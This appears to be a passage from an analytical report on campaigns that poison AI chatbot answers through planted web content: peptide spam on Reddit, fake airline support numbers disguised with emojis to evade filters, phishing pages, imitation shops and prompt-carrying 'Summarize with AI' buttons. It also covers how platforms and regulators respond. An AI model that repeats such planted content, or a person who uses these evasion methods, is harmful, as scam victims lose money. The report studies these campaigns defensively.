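A tester could fairly easily measure whether a line about a "trusted source" changes what the assistant recommends or only which pages it cites. The tester would set up two groups of new accounts, click the button in only one group, and ask both for recommendations over the following weeks, on the company's subject and on unrelated subjects.

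### Spam on Reddit

Instead of waiting for a click, sellers can post on sites that chatbots already use as sources. In June 2026, Koebler reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that companies selling peptides, short chains of amino acids marketed as health aids, had been spamming the Reddit forum r/biohackers to influence AI answers. Company executives and outside studies rank Reddit among the sources that chatbots cite most, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026).

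The spam exists, but the best estimate of its effect comes from a simulation. When Cornell Tech researchers added one short sentence to search snippets, a research agent named an invented supplement for 10% of the questions. The researchers altered one page for each group of questions, whereas a real peptide seller can post in hundreds of threads. However, the seller can't choose which text appears in the snippet and may have comments deleted.

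Peptides suit this kind of campaign because new compounds and small suppliers have few independent reviews, so a handful of forum posts may be most of what a search finds. Pennick would have a harder time on a printer forum, where many members can check claims against their own experience.

### False support numbers

Criminals can profit from a much smaller change to an answer, such as a fake airline phone number. They don't have to add praise or arguments, and a customer whose flight has just been cancelled may call the number without checking it.

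In September 2026, three Israeli researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, described a large operation of this kind under the name Dark Sourcery. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), their detection system found active attacks on 374 brands, including Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. Thousands of new posts appear each day on social media and on government and university websites. The posts contain phone numbers with emojis and unusual characters inserted, which helps the posts get past filters while AI systems can still read the numbers.

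Callers reach a professional-sounding call centre that offers to do what they asked but charges far more than the official price. Some victims may therefore never realise they called the wrong company, which would make the harm hard to measure.

The volume of posts probably helps the attackers. In the earlier comparison of 13 models, one planted source changed fewer answers than several sources that agreed. A number that appears on a university site, a government site and a social network looks independently confirmed, even if one person posted it on all three.

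Graphika, which analyses online influence and fraud, found similar scams in which scammers had placed documents with false support numbers for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App on hacked WordPress sites. In some cases, search engines' AI features presented these as the numbers to call to report fraud, so fraud victims could end up calling another scammer.

People who called phone numbers shown in Google's AI summaries reported unauthorised charges and other financial losses, according to the OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, which relays victims' accounts without investigating them. The losses predate the Dark Sourcery report, and nothing ties them to the same group.

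These reports are hard to verify because a chatbot's answers vary. The security firm Aurascape reported false airline phone numbers in Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Gizmodo later ran a few quick tests and could not get a fake number. Perplexity's answer recommended using the contact details on the airline's own website. Perplexity might have fixed the problem, or the false numbers might have been rare from the start.

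Suppose a chatbot gives a false number in 2% of its answers to a question. A tester who asks 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing it (0.98^20), and would need to ask about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A 2% error rate would still matter for an airline whose passengers ask the question thousands of times a day.

### Phishing pages and imitation shops

Phishing pages imitate a bank or another trusted site to steal passwords. Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры взломали ИИ-поиск* ("Hackers have broken AI search"), covers research by Netcraft, a company that sells phishing detection and takedowns. The headline finding is that a new GEO method doubles the chance of phishing appearing in ChatGPT's answers. The significance of this depends on the starting rate. An increase from 20% to 40% would be alarming. One from 0.1% to 0.2% would affect few users but might still be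 profitable for the criminal.

Fake shops are the other common case. TechSpot's *PSA* reports a warning from Ask Silver, a scam-checking service with an interest in publicising scams. Ask Silver found that ChatGPT recommended copies of defunct shops' websites, built to steal customers' bank details.

In Podqi's larger shopping test, 4% to 15% of answers included a risky site. Landymore reports that in 34% of those answers, the chatbots showed the site without recommending it or warning against it. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers that included a risky site. Questions about a brand's regional websites seemed to produce risky answers more often than other questions did.

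That last detail may explain some of the results. If a brand has no separate website for Canada, a question about its Canadian site contains a false premise, much like the leading questions in NewsGuard's audits. A fake site with "Canada" in its address could then be the closest match on the web. Small brands also have fewer official pages and less press coverage, so a fake site has less to compete with.

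### Why a bad site in an answer doesn't prove poisoning

A fake shop may appear in an answer simply because it ranks well in ordinary search. Its reputation may come from an earlier site, for example if a scammer bought the lapsed domain of a shop that people still link to. Or the model may have generated a plausible web address that happens to belong to someone else.

The customer loses the same amount of money in each case, but the remedies differ. Better ranking would help with a site that fools ordinary search. A model that invents addresses needs to check them before answering. Removing planted posts would solve neither problem.

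Running the same questions through ordinary search would be a useful control. If the fake shop ranked just as highly there, the chatbot would merely be repeating a search engine's mistake. Blocking the suspect pages and asking again, as in the propaganda audits, would help show whether those pages caused the answer. Evidence about the attacker can also help, since someone who puts a chatbot prompt behind a button is clearly targeting chatbots.

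The table shows how much of the route from planted text to harm each body of evidence covers.

| Campaign | Text planted | Text reached the model | Answer changed | User harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese article network | Yes; two purchases confirmed, the rest inferred | Yes, for most assistants | Distinctive claims repeated; effect on brand mentions unknown | Not studied |
| Chinese television demonstration | Yes | Yes, since assistants named an invented product | Yes | No, staged |
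| "Summarize with AI" links | Yes, 50 prompts | Stored in memory in a demonstration | Not measured | Hypothetical examples only |
| Peptide spam on Reddit | Yes | Likely | In a simulation of similar spam | No direct evidence |
| False support numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes, wrong numbers given | Losses reported in 2025; overcharging described in 2026 |
| Netcraft's phishing findings | Yes | Yes | Reported, without a known starting rate | No direct evidence |
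| Podqi's risky shops | Fake sites exist; aim unknown | Yes | Unknown without a control | Not measured |

The evidence is most complete for false support numbers. They can be checked against the official number, and they serve no purpose except to attract calls. Brand promotion is harder to judge because there may be good reasons to recommend the brand.

### Responses by platforms and regulators

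In July, Vivek reported in *Reddit’s AI is hunting brands that dress marketing slop up* (2026) that Reddit had started using language models to find marketers who plant conversations. Reddit's AI tools reduced users' exposure to spam by 20% and removed nearly two million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026).

Neither figure measures what chatbots retrieve. Exposure depends mostly on popular new posts, while a search engine may return a three-year-old thread that hardly anyone reads. Removing fake votes could help if it keeps planted comments from rising to the top of a thread, where a snippet is more likely to include them. To find out, Reddit or an outside auditor would have to track how often AI answers cite posts that Reddit later identifies as spam.

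Google told the Dark Sourcery researchers that misleading AI answers were outside the scope of its programme for rewarding people who report security flaws, according to Globes. It may still treat the numbers as spam and remove them by other means. OpenAI closed the researchers' report as "not reproducible" because its model's answers vary. That reason is weaker than Google's, because when answers vary, the question should be repeated many times to measure how often the misleading answer appears. Several of the impersonated companies also declined to act, because nobody had broken into their systems.

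Microsoft filters known attack patterns in Copilot and tries to separate a user's instructions from outside content. That separation may not help much against the buttons, because their pre-filled text arrives as the user's own message. Asking users to confirm each new memory would address the problem more directly.

China has gone furthest in treating the problem as a regulatory one. After the March broadcast, the Cyberspace Administration of China began a campaign against misuse of AI, and in one bulletin it described malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning. Tang and colleagues observed the network responding by changing its titles. On the main Bilibili accounts, titles promising a ranking fell from 50% of placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts posting each month did not fall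 after the broadcast.

The bicycle campaign abruptly changed its format in September, around the time of the bulletin. Many of its new articles warned that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then gave the client's "real" position. The researchers can't show that the bulletin caused the change. A filter designed to detect rankings would have missed these articles.

They recommend that platforms look for coordinated accounts instead of suspicious articles, and that assistants count a cluster of related pages as one source. Matching titles alone would miss most of the network, since only 14% of the placements they compared had a near-identical title on another account. Accounts are also easy to replace. Of those that joined in 2025, 56% had posted no placements in the last 60 days of the study, so a ban may come after the owner has stopped using the account. Deleting the old articles would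 still help, because an assistant can retrieve them long after the account stops posting.
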